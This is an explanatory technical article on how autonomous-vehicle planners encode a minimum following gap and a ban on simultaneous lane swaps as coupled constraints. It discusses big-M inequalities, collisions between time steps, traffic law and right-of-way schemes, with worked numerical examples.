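# Minimum-gap and lane-change rules for autonomous vehicles in shared traffic

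## What are the two safety rules, and who is meant to follow them?

An automated car's software plans a speed and a lane for each moment of the next few seconds, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again. Two simple rules recur in research on how such cars can share a motorway. One sets a minimum gap, the smallest allowed distance along the road between two vehicles in the same lane. The other forbids lane swaps, in which two vehicles side by side in adjacent lanes move into each other's lanes at the same moment. Both rules concern pairs of vehicles, so the software cannot ensure that a car follows them by checking only that car's plan.

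Suppose three cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a three-lane motorway, where the minimum gap is 40 metres. Car A is in the right lane, car B is level with it in the left lane, and car C is in the middle lane, 60 metres ahead of them. Either A or B can safely move in behind C on its own, because the 60-metre gap exceeds the minimum. If both move at once, they end up level with each other in the same lane, which breaks the first rule.

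Now suppose only A has moved, so it is in lane 2 with B alongside in lane 3. A plans to continue into lane 3 just as B plans to move into lane 2. The cars are in different lanes before and after the move, so a planner that checks only the gap between cars in the same lane would not detect the conflict, even though the cars would have to pass through each other to swap lanes. The second rule is meant to prevent this.

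### Positions, lanes and time steps

In *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026) describe each vehicle by its position along the road (s), its speed (v) and its lane number (z). The distance along the road from vehicle i to vehicle j is s_j − s_i, which is positive when j is ahead. A plan lists position, speed and lane at every future time step, together with the accelerations and lane changes that produce them. The planning horizon is the number of steps a plan covers. In their simulations, a step lasts 0.3 seconds and the horizon is 30 steps, so a plan reaches about nine seconds ahead.

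The model has no positions between lanes. A car is in lane 1 at one step and in lane 2 at the next, whereas a real lane change takes several seconds. A swap can therefore pass a check on the gap, because the dangerous part happens between two steps, when the model doesn't describe the road.

Each plan also has a cost. Käfer and colleagues raise the cost when a car departs from its preferred speed or lane, accelerates or brakes hard, or changes lanes. These costs trade off against one another, so a car may stay in a slow lane for a while because changing lanes would cost more than the delay. A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its cost. The plans that meet every constraint make up the feasible set. The simplest kind of constraint, such as a limit on a car's own acceleration, depends only on that car's plan.

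The minimum gap and the ban on lane swaps are coupled constraints, meaning that whether they hold depends on the plans of two or more vehicles together. In the earlier example, A and B are on either side of the free space in the middle lane. Each can stay or move, and of the four combinations, only the one in which both move is infeasible. A's feasible choices therefore depend on B's plan. A may stay or move if B stays, but has to stay if B moves.

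The constraint rules out a combination of the two cars' plans but does not determine which car gets the space. In the model of Käfer and colleagues, each car's cost depends only on its own plan, so the two rules are the only link between cars, and no term in the cost rewards leaving room for a neighbour.

Fabiani and Grammatico (2018) had set out both rules eight years earlier in *A Mixed-Logical-Dynamical model for Automated Driving on highways*. They wrote them for what they call selfish vehicles, which each try to improve their own travel time or fuel economy. In one single-lane example, a car speeds up to save time while the car ahead slows down to save fuel. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they lead to a collision. Fabiani and Grammatico (2020) describe a planner that ignores its neighbours' actions as far from safe in *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer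 Potential Game*, and they add the coupled constraints to fix this.

### Shared plans and unknown plans

Who has to follow the rules depends on what the cars can find out about one another. In the shared-plan setting, every car has to follow them. Fabiani and Grammatico assume that the same kind of planner drives every vehicle and that the vehicles exchange their decisions without delays or lost messages. Käfer and colleagues likewise treat driving as a game of complete information, in which every player knows the others' options and costs. A computer can then check a coupled constraint directly, because both vehicles' parts of it are known.

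Engineers have begun to develop standards that let vehicles share their plans. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, distinguishes three things that vehicles may exchange: their state, such as position; their intent, such as a planned trajectory; and proposals for a plan they can agree on, such as a coordinated merge. Sharing state is not enough to check a coupled constraint over a whole horizon, because position and speed describe only the present. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) provides a message format for plans. In Europe, the telecommunications standards institute ETSI was still doing preparatory work a year later. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service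 (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) includes help with lane changes as a use case, and also provides for a prescriptive service open only to authorised users such as the police or rescue services.

On an ordinary road, an automated car still has to drive safely without cooperation, among people whose plans its software can only predict. SAE cautions that its taxonomy is not meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

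A gap that is long enough when cars share their plans can be far too short when a person is driving the car ahead. Suppose one car follows another at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind. That gap is enough if the car ahead has transmitted a plan to hold its speed for the next nine seconds and keeps to it. But suppose a person is driving the car ahead and brakes hard for a dog. If the follower takes one second to begin braking, it covers 30 metres in that second and hits the car in front, even with equally good brakes.

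The two cars' brakes may also differ. *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of slides by Weast from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, compares stopping distances from about 100 km/h. A 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 needs about 31 metres, and a 1996 Honda Civic about 44. Identifying the vehicle ahead as a car is therefore not enough to determine how quickly it can stop.

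Lane changes have the same problem. In Fabiani and Grammatico's model, a vehicle cannot change lanes unless its indicator is on, so an unlit indicator means that the vehicle will stay in its lane for the next step. On a real road, a vehicle with an unlit indicator may still change lanes, because people forget to signal or signal halfway through the move. A lit indicator is weak evidence too. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, warns that another driver may have left an indicator on by mistake.

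Predictions help, but they can't cover everything a person could do. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a car with other vehicles on all sides. If they close in, the car in the middle can do nothing to prevent a collision. Any guarantee of safety in mixed traffic therefore has to rest on assumptions about the other drivers. Hasuo likens these assumptions to contracts, in which each participant keeps to certain limits and may rely on the rest to do so. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the published set of driving rules he discusses, computes safe distances by assuming the worst behaviour within such limits. The limits don't specify what the car ahead will do, so the gap has to be large enough for anything they allow.

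### What the law already asks of human drivers

Human drivers have always worked in the unknown-plan setting, and traffic law contains a version of both rules. Article 13 of the United Nations Convention on Road Traffic (Vienna, 1968) requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep enough distance "to avoid collision if the vehicle in front should suddenly slow down or stop". The article doesn't specify that distance in metres, so the driver has to judge it.

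Article 17 puts a matching duty on the driver in front, who may not brake abruptly unless safety requires it. Together, the two articles come close to what Hasuo calls a contract, but they barely reduce the gap the follower needs, because a driver who brakes for a good reason brakes just as hard. Outside built-up areas, the convention also generally requires drivers of vehicles over 3.5 tonnes or longer than 10 metres to leave enough space ahead for an overtaking vehicle to move into safely.

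Britain's Highway Code sets a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. At the 70 mph motorway limit, two seconds is about 63 metres. Because the gap is measured in seconds, the distance grows with speed and drivers don't have to calculate it. *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main roads, explains how to check the gap. When the vehicle ahead passes a fixed object such as a bridge or a sign, the driver starts to say "Only a fool breaks the two-second rule". A driver who reaches the object before finishing the sentence is too close.

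The same Highway Code rule also contains a stricter measure, that drivers should never get closer than the overall stopping distance. That distance would protect a driver even if the vehicle in front stopped dead, as it might if it hit something. The two-second gap depends on the vehicle in front also needing some distance to stop. An engineer who writes a minimum gap into software has to choose explicitly between these two assumptions about the vehicle ahead.

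Tailgating breaks the minimum-gap rule. According to National Highways, it is a factor in one in eight collisions on its network, and a driver caught by police may get a £100 charge and three penalty points. National Highways adds that drivers can also end up too close unintentionally, for instance when another vehicle cuts in front of them. The two rules are therefore connected, because one driver's lane change can take away another driver's safe gap.

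Article 14 of the convention requires drivers to make sure, before changing lanes, that they can do so without risk of endangering road users behind, ahead or about to pass, given those users' position, direction and speed. Drivers must also signal clearly and keep signalling throughout the manoeuvre. The Highway Code adds that a lane change should not force anyone else to change course or speed, and that signalling does not give a driver priority.

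These duties implicitly cover the lane swap. Two drivers side by side must each stay in their lane because they can see the other's car in the space they want to enter. A planner can make a mistake here that a person would not, because it works from predicted positions and predicts that the space will be empty. The free space between A and B is harder for people. Both drivers see that the middle lane is clear, and only an indicator or a drift towards the line warns either of them.

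### Planning, monitoring and judging

The same rule can do three different jobs in an automated car, and each asks something different of its wording.

Käfer and colleagues, like Fabiani and Grammatico, use the rule to limit planning, so the car discards any plan that breaks it before acting. The rule must hold at every step of the planning horizon, so checking it requires predicting the other vehicles' positions, and the check is only as reliable as those predictions.

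A monitor runs while the car is driving and takes over when the car is about to break a rule. Weast calls this arrangement "doer and checker", in which an AI-based planner proposes an action and a separate checker tests whether it is safe. Hasuo describes a related design with two controllers. The complex controller is designed for comfort, progress and fuel efficiency as well as safety, while the simple one is designed mainly for safety. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the safety condition is close to failing and switches back once the condition holds again.

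This approach requires no proof about the complex controller, which may contain machine-learned parts that are hard to verify. However, the rule must be checkable from present quantities alone, and it must come with an action that works from that moment on, which RSS calls the proper response. This response may be harsh on passengers, so a car whose monitor intervenes often is safe but unpleasant to ride in.

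The third use of the rule is to judge a vehicle's driving afterward. Hasuo suggests scoring a drive by the margin by which it met the safety conditions, with a negative score where it broke them. Weast proposes RSS as a performance benchmark for regulators. Hasuo would also use the rule to settle liability after a crash, by identifying the participant who failed to respect the common principles of responsible driving.

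A coupled constraint alone is not enough for that, because "These two cars were closer than the minimum gap" is equally true of both cars. If a car cuts in, changing lanes to end up 15 metres ahead of a car already in the target lane, distance alone would count against the driver behind, who did nothing. RSS therefore adds principles that assign the duty to one side, including that a driver must not hit the car in front and must not cut in recklessly. Some versions of the score that Hasuo mentions also depend on whether the car made the proper response when it needed to, so a follower who braked at once after the cut-in is scored differently from one who drove on.

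## How is the minimum gap written as a constraint?

A planner can reject a plan for breaking the minimum gap only if the rule is a formula in quantities that the plan contains. Fabiani and Grammatico wrote such a formula in 2018 and kept it in 2020, and Käfer and colleagues use the same one. For any two vehicles i and j, at every time step t of the planning horizon:

if z_i(t) = z_j(t), then |s_j(t) − s_i(t)| ≥ d_s

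If the two vehicles have the same lane number, the distance between them along the road must be at least d_s, the minimum gap. The vertical bars give the absolute value of the distance, so the rule applies whichever vehicle is in front. The rule does not apply if the lane numbers differ.

### What the minimum gap has to cover

Käfer and colleagues give each vehicle a fixed minimum gap, d_s. Fabiani and Grammatico make the gap a linear function of the vehicle's own speed, because people drive closer to the car ahead when they are going slowly. In Käfer and colleagues' randomised simulations, the cars' preferred speeds range from 80 to 160 km/h. A fixed gap of 40 metres would put a follower 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead at the lower speed and 0.9 seconds behind at the higher. A gap of 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel would be 38 metres at 80 km/h and 72 metres at 160 km/h. In a queue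 moving at 5 metres per second, it would be 12.5 metres, and a fixed 40 metres would waste most of the road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a linear gap is an approximation, but it keeps the constraint linear, which makes the problem easier to solve.

Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat (2026), in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic*, use a fixed gap as a constraint and a larger, speed-dependent gap as a target. The planner minimizes the total shortfall from such targets before it considers comfort or fuel. If the speed-dependent gap were also a constraint, a cut-in could leave the planner with no feasible plan. Suppose a car needs 60 metres at its current speed and another driver cuts in 25 metres ahead. Every plan starts from that position, so every plan breaks a strict 60-metre rule at the first step. With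 a strict minimum of 10 metres and a target of 60, the car still has plans to choose from, and the best of them rebuild the gap.

The minimum gap also has to include the length of the vehicles, because the model treats each one as a single point. If that point is the centre, two 4.5-metre cars touch when their positions are 4.5 metres apart. Hasanzadeh and colleagues measure positions at the centres, so they add half the combined length of the two vehicles to every required gap. Neither Fabiani and Grammatico nor Käfer and colleagues have a separate term for length, so their d_s has to include it. A d_s of 20 metres between centres leaves 15.5 metres of clear road between two 4.5-metre cars, but only 9.5 metres between one of those cars and a 16.5-metre lorry.

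### Passing through between two steps

The gap rule alone does not prevent collisions, because the planner checks it only at the time steps. A fast car can be far enough behind a slow one at one step and far enough ahead at the next, having driven through it without breaking the rule. This is how the collision happens in Fabiani and Grammatico's example, where a car trying to save time is behind one trying to save fuel.

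For this to happen with a constant gap, the distance to the slow car has to go from at least d_s to at most −d_s in a single step, a change of at least 2 d_s. In one step, the distance changes by the closing speed (the speed at which the rear car gains on the front one) multiplied by the length of the step. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it changes by 30 metres in the 3-second steps that Fabiani and Grammatico use, so a car can pass through another if d_s is 15 metres or less. If d_s is 30 metres, the closing speed has to be at least 20 metres per second, as when a car travelling at 108 km/h comes up behind a queue moving at 36 km/h.

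Käfer and colleagues use 0.3-second steps, so the same closing speed of 10 metres per second changes the distance by only 3 metres per step. One car could then pass through another only if d_s were 1.5 metres or less, which is shorter than a car. Käfer and colleagues add no condition on the order of the cars, and at this step length they hardly need one. Even a car doing 160 km/h gains only 13.3 metres per step on a stationary car, so any d_s above 6.7 metres rules out passing through. Only the short step prevents it, and the same rule with 3-second steps would not.

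Collisions between time steps are a long-standing problem for planners based on mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with both continuous variables, such as speed, and whole-number variables, such as lane. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) describes the early remedy of using short steps and modelling obstacles as larger than they are. Shorter steps make the problem slower to solve, but longer steps need larger modelled obstacles, which can cause needless detours or leave the vehicle with no feasible plan.

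*Iterative MILP Methods for Vehicle Control Problems* describes a way to add checks only where needed. The planner solves the problem with a few check times, looks for collisions in the resulting path, adds check times during each collision and solves again. In one example, this method uses nine check times, while a fine, evenly spaced grid uses 50.

According to Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, the standard remedy requires the vehicle to be on the same side of the obstacle at two successive steps. On open ground this excludes some safe paths, such as one that cuts diagonally past a corner. In a single lane it excludes no safe paths, because the only sides are "behind" and "ahead", and a car that stays in its lane can't safely get from one to the other.

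### Two repairs

Fabiani and Grammatico have tried two ways to stop cars passing through each other. In 2018, they limited how much of the free space two cars may use up in one step. If the distance between the cars is d, the free space is d − d_s, and at most half of it may disappear during a step of length τ:

closing speed ≤ (d − d_s) / (2τ)

In 2020, Fabiani and Grammatico replaced this free-space rule with an order rule, which forbids two cars in the same lane to change places. One way to write the order rule is to multiply the distance at one step by the distance at the next and require that the product not be negative. That would multiply two variables together, which makes the constraint nonlinear, so they limit the closing speed instead:

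closing speed ≤ d / τ

Suppose the distance is 50 metres, d_s is a constant 30 metres and a step lasts 3 seconds. The free-space rule limits the closing speed to 20 / 6, or 3.3 metres per second. The order rule alone would allow 16.7 metres per second, enough for the rear car to reach the front one in one step. But the gap rule also applies at the next step and requires 30 metres to remain, so the distance can shrink by at most 20 metres, which limits the closing speed to 6.7 metres per second.

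The free-space rule is more cautious than necessary for two cars that stay in one lane. It lets the distance between them shrink from 50 metres to 40, then 35, then 32.5, but never to 30. The order rule and the gap rule together let the rear car reduce the distance to 30 metres in a single step.

The free-space rule applies whenever two cars share a lane now, but the order rule applies only if they will also share it at the next step. A car about to pull out and overtake is therefore exempt from the order rule, though the free-space rule still restricts its movement.

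With long time steps, this exemption can allow a collision. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another, gains 40 metres during a 3-second step and ends the step in the next lane, 10 metres ahead. The plan satisfies the gap rule at the start, and neither the gap rule nor the order rule applies at the end because the cars are in different lanes. The model doesn't specify when the car left its lane, so it may have driven through the other car before changing lanes. The free-space rule excludes this plan because a car at the minimum gap may not move any closer.

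### From "if" to linear inequalities

Solvers for mixed-integer programs work mainly with linear inequalities, but the gap rule contains an "if" and, inside the absolute value, an "or". The usual way to write the rule as linear inequalities is to add variables that can only be 0 or 1 and a constant large enough to switch an inequality off.

Let d be the position of vehicle j minus that of vehicle i. Let α be 1 if the two vehicles share a lane and 0 if they don't, and let β be 1 if j is ahead and 0 if it is behind. Suppose that d_s is 30 metres and that the planner considers only vehicles within 200 metres. These two inequalities then express the gap rule:

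d ≥ 30 − 230(1 − α) − 230(1 − β)

−d ≥ 30 − 230(1 − α) − 230β

Subtracting 230 from 30 gives −200. Every distance the planner considers meets that bound, so the inequality no longer restricts anything.

| Situation | α | β | First inequality | Second inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane, j ahead | 1 | 1 | d ≥ 30 | d ≤ 200 |
| Same lane, j behind | 1 | 0 | d ≥ −200 | d ≤ −30 |
| Different lanes, j ahead | 0 | 1 | d ≥ −200 | d ≤ 430 |
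| Different lanes, j behind | 0 | 0 | d ≥ −430 | d ≤ 200 |

Engineers call this a big-M constraint because they write the large constant as M. Such constraints are also common outside motorway planning. *Distributed Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Mixed-Traffic Intersection Control* (2025) uses them at junctions, including to keep two automated cars from occupying conflicting zones at the same time. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) extends the choice between ahead and behind to four regions around each neighbouring car by adding one on each side.

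Hasanzadeh and colleagues don't need β, because their planner receives the predicted traffic sorted into a nearest front vehicle and a nearest rear vehicle for each lane. This makes the problem smaller but fixes the order of the vehicles in advance. While the car is in a lane, it has to stay behind the vehicle labelled as the front one in the prediction.

The inequalities above work only if α is correct. A solver looking for the cheapest plan would otherwise set α to 0 for two cars in the same lane and so escape the rule. Fabiani and Grammatico prevent this with a set of standard patterns. One of them makes a variable equal to 1 exactly when some quantity reaches a threshold. For β and distances between −200 and 200 metres, it consists of two inequalities, in which ε is a very small number:

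200β ≤ d + 200

(200 + ε)β ≥ d + ε

If d is 50, the second inequality requires β to be at least about 0.25, so β must be 1. If d is −50, the first requires β to be at most 0.75, so β must be 0. For α, Fabiani and Grammatico apply the same idea twice to the difference between the lane numbers. One helper variable is 1 when the difference is zero or less, and another is 1 when it is zero or more. Both are 1 only when the cars are in the same lane, and three more inequalities, for a total of seven, make α equal to 1 in exactly that case.

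Their final form of the gap rule is a single inequality:

−2αβd + αd_s + αd ≤ 0

If j is 50 metres ahead in the same lane and d_s is 30, the left side is −100 + 30 + 50 = −20, so the plan is allowed. If j is 20 metres ahead, the left side is −40 + 30 + 20 = 10, and the plan breaks the rule. If the vehicles are in different lanes, α is 0 and so is every term. The products are not linear, so Fabiani and Grammatico replace each one with a new variable and add inequalities that force the variable to equal the product.

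This makes each car's problem large. In the 2020 paper, it has (28 × neighbours + 5) variables and (88 × neighbours + 7) constraints per time step. Of the 88 constraints for each neighbour, 25 express the gap rule, 30 the order rule and 33 the ban on lane swaps. The 2018 paper, which used the free-space rule, had 21 variables and 67 constraints per neighbour. The two big-M inequalities above, together with the seven constraints that determine α, would express the 2020 gap rule in nine constraints instead of 25. The solver could then choose β freely, because either value of β keeps the cars at least 30 metres apart.

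Shorter time steps make the problem larger. With eight neighbours, the 2020 formulas give 229 variables and 711 constraints per step. Covering nine seconds therefore takes 687 variables and 2,133 constraints with 3-second steps, but 6,870 variables and 21,330 constraints with 0.3-second steps.

If the large constant is too small, the inequalities forbid safe plans. With 100 in place of 230, for example, they would not allow two cars in the same lane to be more than 70 metres apart. If the constant is too large, rounding can weaken the rule. AIMMS's *Integrality Focus*, a page of documentation for optimisation software, explains that a solver by default accepts a value as high as 0.00001 as zero. The solver may likewise accept an α of 0.99999 as one. With a constant of one million, that error would reduce the required gap from 30 metres to 20, whereas with 230 it would reduce the gap by about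 two millimetres.

Fabiani and Grammatico use Gurobi's solver. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* describes such constraints as a regular source of instability and recommends using the tightest bound the modeller knows. If no tight bound is available, it suggests giving the solver the if-then condition directly, which can be more accurate but often takes longer.

### Listing the free intervals

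Käfer and colleagues avoid most of this translation by planning for one car at a time while the other cars' plans stay fixed. Every other car's position at each step is then known, so the planner can compute the free parts of each lane before optimising.

Suppose a lane is 300 metres long, with other cars at 80 and 150 metres, and d_s is 20 metres. The planner removes every position less than 20 metres from either car, which blocks the stretches between 60 and 100 metres and between 130 and 170 metres. The intervals 0–60, 100–130 and 170–300 metres remain free. They include their end points because a distance of exactly 20 metres is allowed. A car fits between two others only if they are at least 2 d_s apart, so with a d_s of 40 metres, the blocked stretches would overlap and the middle interval would disappear.

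The free part of the lane is awkward for a solver because it isn't convex. A set is convex if every point between two allowed points is also allowed, and here 50 and 110 metres are allowed but 80 is not. Each free interval is convex on its own. Käfer and colleagues make every free interval, at every step and in every lane, a node in a graph, and link it to intervals at the next step in the same lane or a neighbouring one. A plan is a path through this graph, with a position and a speed at every node. The solver still needs on/off variables, but they now record which links the path uses instead of the lane and order of every pair of cars.

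These links allow cars to pass through each other if the steps are long. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026) describes the standard version of the method, in which a link joins two regions only if they overlap, so the path is a continuous curve that never leaves free space. Käfer and colleagues link intervals at successive steps whenever the car's speed and acceleration allow the move, even if the intervals don't overlap.

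In the example above, suppose the two other cars travel at 20 metres per second and the planning car is at 60 metres, at the end of the first interval. After 0.3 seconds, the free interval between the other cars begins at 106 metres, and the planning car would need to travel at 153 metres per second to reach it. After 3 seconds, the interval begins at 160 metres, and 33 metres per second (120 km/h) is enough. The planner would then accept driving through the car ahead as an ordinary move.

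### When vehicles need different gaps

So far every vehicle has had the same minimum gap, but Käfer and colleagues let d_s differ between vehicles. A loaded lorry, for example, might need more room than a car. Each vehicle's rule applies to its distance from every other vehicle in its lane, so two vehicles in the same lane must be at least the larger of their two gaps apart to satisfy both rules. However, the free intervals depend only on the planning vehicle's gap.

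Suppose a car's minimum gap, d_s, is 20 metres and a lorry's is 40. The lorry is at 150 metres, so the car's planner treats the road from 170 metres onwards as free and may put the car at 175. This satisfies the car's rule but breaks the lorry's. When the lorry plans next, it may be able to slow down and restore its 40 metres. If the conflict comes too early in the plan for that, the lorry has no feasible plan. The problem can't arise if all vehicles have the same d_s, and Käfer and colleagues don't randomise d_s in their simulations.

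Fabiani and Grammatico avoid the problem by requiring a car's new plan to satisfy its neighbours' constraints as well as its own. They need this even for identical cars, because the minimum gap in their model depends on speed. If the gap is two seconds of travel, a car doing 20 metres per second needs 40 metres and one doing 30 metres per second needs 60. When the slower car is 50 metres in front of the faster one, the distance satisfies only the slower car's constraint.

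In Käfer and colleagues' method, the simplest repair would be to block the larger of the two gaps on both sides of each vehicle. Around the lorry at 150 metres, the car would then have to avoid the road between 110 and 190 metres. This is more than safety requires, because the lorry needs its 40-metre gap only to avoid hitting a vehicle in front of it. If only the following vehicle's gap counted, the car would have to stay 20 metres behind the lorry or 40 metres ahead of it, and the blocked stretch would shrink to 130–190 metres. Hasanzadeh and colleagues similarly set target gaps for lane changes so that the gap ahead grows with the planning car's own speed and the gap behind grows with the speed of the vehicle that will be following it.

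## How is a simultaneous lane swap ruled out?

Two cars that swap lanes never have the same lane number, so the gap rule doesn't stop them. In Fabiani and Grammatico's example, car i is in lane 1, the right-hand lane, and car j is level with it in lane 2. Neither can change lanes alone, because it would end up level with the other car in the same lane. But each planner predicts that the other car will leave its lane, so both cars move in the same step and collide.

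Having the cars plan one after the other doesn't prevent a simultaneous swap. Suppose j already plans to move from lane 2 to lane 1 in six seconds, when i is expected to be 40 metres behind it. Car i then replans while j's plan stays fixed. Under j's plan, lane 2 is free from the moment j leaves it, so i's planner may have i speed up, draw level with j and move into lane 2 just as j moves out. Käfer and colleagues therefore need a rule about swaps even though their vehicles update their plans one at a time.

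### Which joint moves the rules forbid

The table shows what two cars can do in one step if they start and stay level. The last column applies the definition of lateral safety from Fabiani and Grammatico's 2020 paper, taken literally.

| Lanes at the start | Joint move | Gap rule | Ban on swaps | 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i in 1, j in 2 | Both stay | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| i in 1, j in 2 | Only i moves, to lane 2 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
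| i in 1, j in 2 | Only j moves, to lane 1 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| i in 1, j in 2 | They swap lanes | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| i in 1, j in 2 | i moves to lane 2 while j moves to lane 3 | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| i in 1, j in 3 | Both move to lane 2 | Forbids | Allows | Allows |

Together, the gap rule and the ban on swaps stop two level cars from changing their left-right order. If car j starts to the left of car i, j's lane number minus i's is positive. For j to end up on the right, that difference must become negative, so it must either be zero at some step, which the gap rule forbids, or jump from 1 to −1, which is the banned swap.

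When two cars enter lane 2 from opposite sides, the gap rule is enough if the planner knows both plans, because both cars would be in lane 2 at the next step. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) reports that a 1998 safety analysis from PATH, a Californian programme on automated highways, left out the case of two cars heading for the same lane.

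### Two wordings of the rule

The ban on swaps and the 2020 definition look alike when written as formulas. Both apply when the cars are close together and in adjacent lanes. The ban on swaps is:

not both z_i(t+1) = z_j(t) and z_j(t+1) = z_i(t)

The 2020 definition is:

z_i(t+1) ≠ z_j(t) and z_j(t+1) ≠ z_i(t)

The ban only prevents cars i and j from moving into each other's lanes at the same time. The definition also prevents either car from entering the lane the other occupies now, even if the other is leaving for a third lane.

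Fabiani and Grammatico enforce lateral safety with a rule about indicators. Car i must keep its lane if car j is close by in the lane to the left of i, i's left indicator is on and j's right indicator is on. When i follows j to the left, both cars have their left indicators on, so the rule doesn't apply. They state that the rule guarantees lateral safety, but their proof considers only the full swap, so it establishes a weaker property than the one they define. Käfer and colleagues describe their own rule as a ban on simultaneous swaps, which also doesn't rule out one car following another to the left.

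In the model, car i can safely follow car j by moving into the lane j is leaving, because both cars shift one lane to the left and stay a lane apart. On a road, this is safe only if j completes its move. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and a lane change takes 4.5 seconds. The cars start 1.7 metres apart. If j signals but stays in its lane because a motorcycle has appeared in lane 3, i reaches j after about two seconds.

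The 2020 definition would make i wait for one step. By then, j has covered about two thirds of the way to lane 3 if steps last 3 seconds, but has moved only about 23 centimetres sideways if they last 0.3 seconds, as in Käfer and colleagues. The stricter wording therefore gives meaningful protection only if a step lasts about as long as a lane change.

### How close is "side by side"?

Both papers limit the ban to cars that are close together along the road, but they set the limit differently. Fabiani and Grammatico use a separate distance, d̂, which is 5 metres in their simulations. The ban should apply when the distance d from i to j is at most 5 metres and at least −5 metres. The published encoding joins these two conditions with "or" instead of "and", so every distance qualifies. For example, a distance of 100 metres qualifies because it is at least −5 metres. The inequalities that follow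 repeat the mistake.

This error makes the rule stricter, so it can't cause a collision. But it forbids harmless moves, because the ban now covers all neighbouring vehicles in adjacent lanes whose indicators point towards each other's lanes, however far apart they are. In the simulations, the objective depends only on speed and lane, so a planner can leave an indicator on without penalty, and an indicator permits a lane change without requiring one. A car 100 metres ahead in lane 2 could therefore stay there with its right indicator on and keep a car in lane 1 from moving left. The patterns for "and" and "or" each take three inequalities, so replacing one with the other is a simple fix that leaves the problem the same size.

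With the "and" in place, however, 5 metres is too short, because the condition tests the distance only at the start of a step. Suppose two 4.5-metre cars have their centres 5.1 metres apart and the rear car is 1 metre per second faster. The rule lets them swap, but the rear car gains 3 metres during a 3-second step, so the cars are partly alongside each other as they cross. To prevent this, d̂ must be at least the length of a car plus the distance the rear car can gain in one step. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the minimum is 34.5 metres. The proof in the 2020 paper assumes that d̂ is large enough but gives no value.

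Käfer and colleagues use the minimum gap, d_s, as the limit. This is more sensible than a limit just long enough to keep the cars from overlapping at the moment the model records the swap, because a real swap takes several seconds. For part of that time each car is in both lanes, and two cars in one lane need the full minimum gap. With 0.3-second steps and the same closing speed, the shorter limit would be 7.5 metres, compared with a d_s of 40 metres.

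Käfer and colleagues enforce the rule by deleting links from the graph in which the planner looks for a path. If j's fixed plan moves it from lane 2 to lane 1 at some step, the planner deletes links that would take i from lane 1 to lane 2 beside it. This is simpler than the 2020 paper's method, which needs 33 constraints per neighbour and time step. However, each link joins whole intervals of road, so deleting one can also rule out safe lane changes. Suppose i may be anywhere between 170 and 300 metres in lane 1, j is at 200 metres in lane 2 and d_s is 20 metres. The swap is dangerous only if i is between 180 and 220 metres, but deleting the link also stops i from changing lanes at 290 metres. To keep that option, the planner would have to split the interval in two and give each part its own link, which Käfer and colleagues do not describe.

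### Who gives way?

Fabiani and Grammatico decide priority by lane number, so the car in the lower lane stays where it is. They argue that drivers normally use the higher lanes for overtaking, so other vehicles should make it easier for an overtaking car to return to the lower lane. The priority has little effect at first because, while i stays in lane 1, the gap rule keeps j from moving in beside it. Usually, neither car changes lanes until one has pulled far enough ahead. The rule also covers only adjacent lanes. It could be extended to two cars moving into the middle lane at once, with the car from lane 1 giving way to the car from lane 3, but the paper doesn't do so.

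Another solution is to allow left and right lane changes at different times. *TRANSIMS traffic flow characteristics* (Nagel, Stretz and colleagues, 1997) describes a traffic simulator that divides each lane into cells 7.5 metres long and moves all vehicles once a second. A car may change lanes only if the cell beside it is vacant, which the simulator checks using the positions at the start of the step. On a two-lane road, this rule prevents swaps because each car occupies the other's target cell. With three lanes, two cars could still move into the same vacant cell in the middle, so the simulator allows moves to the left only in even-numbered steps and moves to the right only in odd-numbered ones.

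Cars that take turns changing lanes don't need to exchange messages, and in the simulator a car waits at most one extra second. On a road, they would need a shared clock, and each turn would have to last as long as a lane change. With 5-second turns, a car that just missed the start of a turn for moving left would wait almost ten seconds for the next one. Human drivers wouldn't know whose turn it was.

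People more often settle such conflicts by who got there first. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, turn this into rules for automated cars. They consider seven manoeuvres by other vehicles that could cross the path of a car changing lanes. The car changing lanes has priority in five of them. In another, it must give way to the vehicle ahead of it in its old lane, which is moving into the same target lane. In the seventh, two cars are moving into the middle lane from opposite sides. Neither has an advantage from its position, so priority goes to the one that first shows its intention to move in. The researchers add that drivers commonly give up for the moment when three or more vehicles are merging at once.

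Zhao and colleagues also let a car ask for space that belongs to someone else. A car that wants to move in fairly close ahead of another signals its request and waits three seconds. Accelerating or sounding the horn counts as a refusal, while slowing down or doing nothing counts as consent. Counting inaction as consent is risky, because a driver who hasn't noticed the request also does nothing. The strategy therefore requires the car changing lanes to stay in its old lane, or go back if it is already partly across, when another car wrongly moves into the same space.

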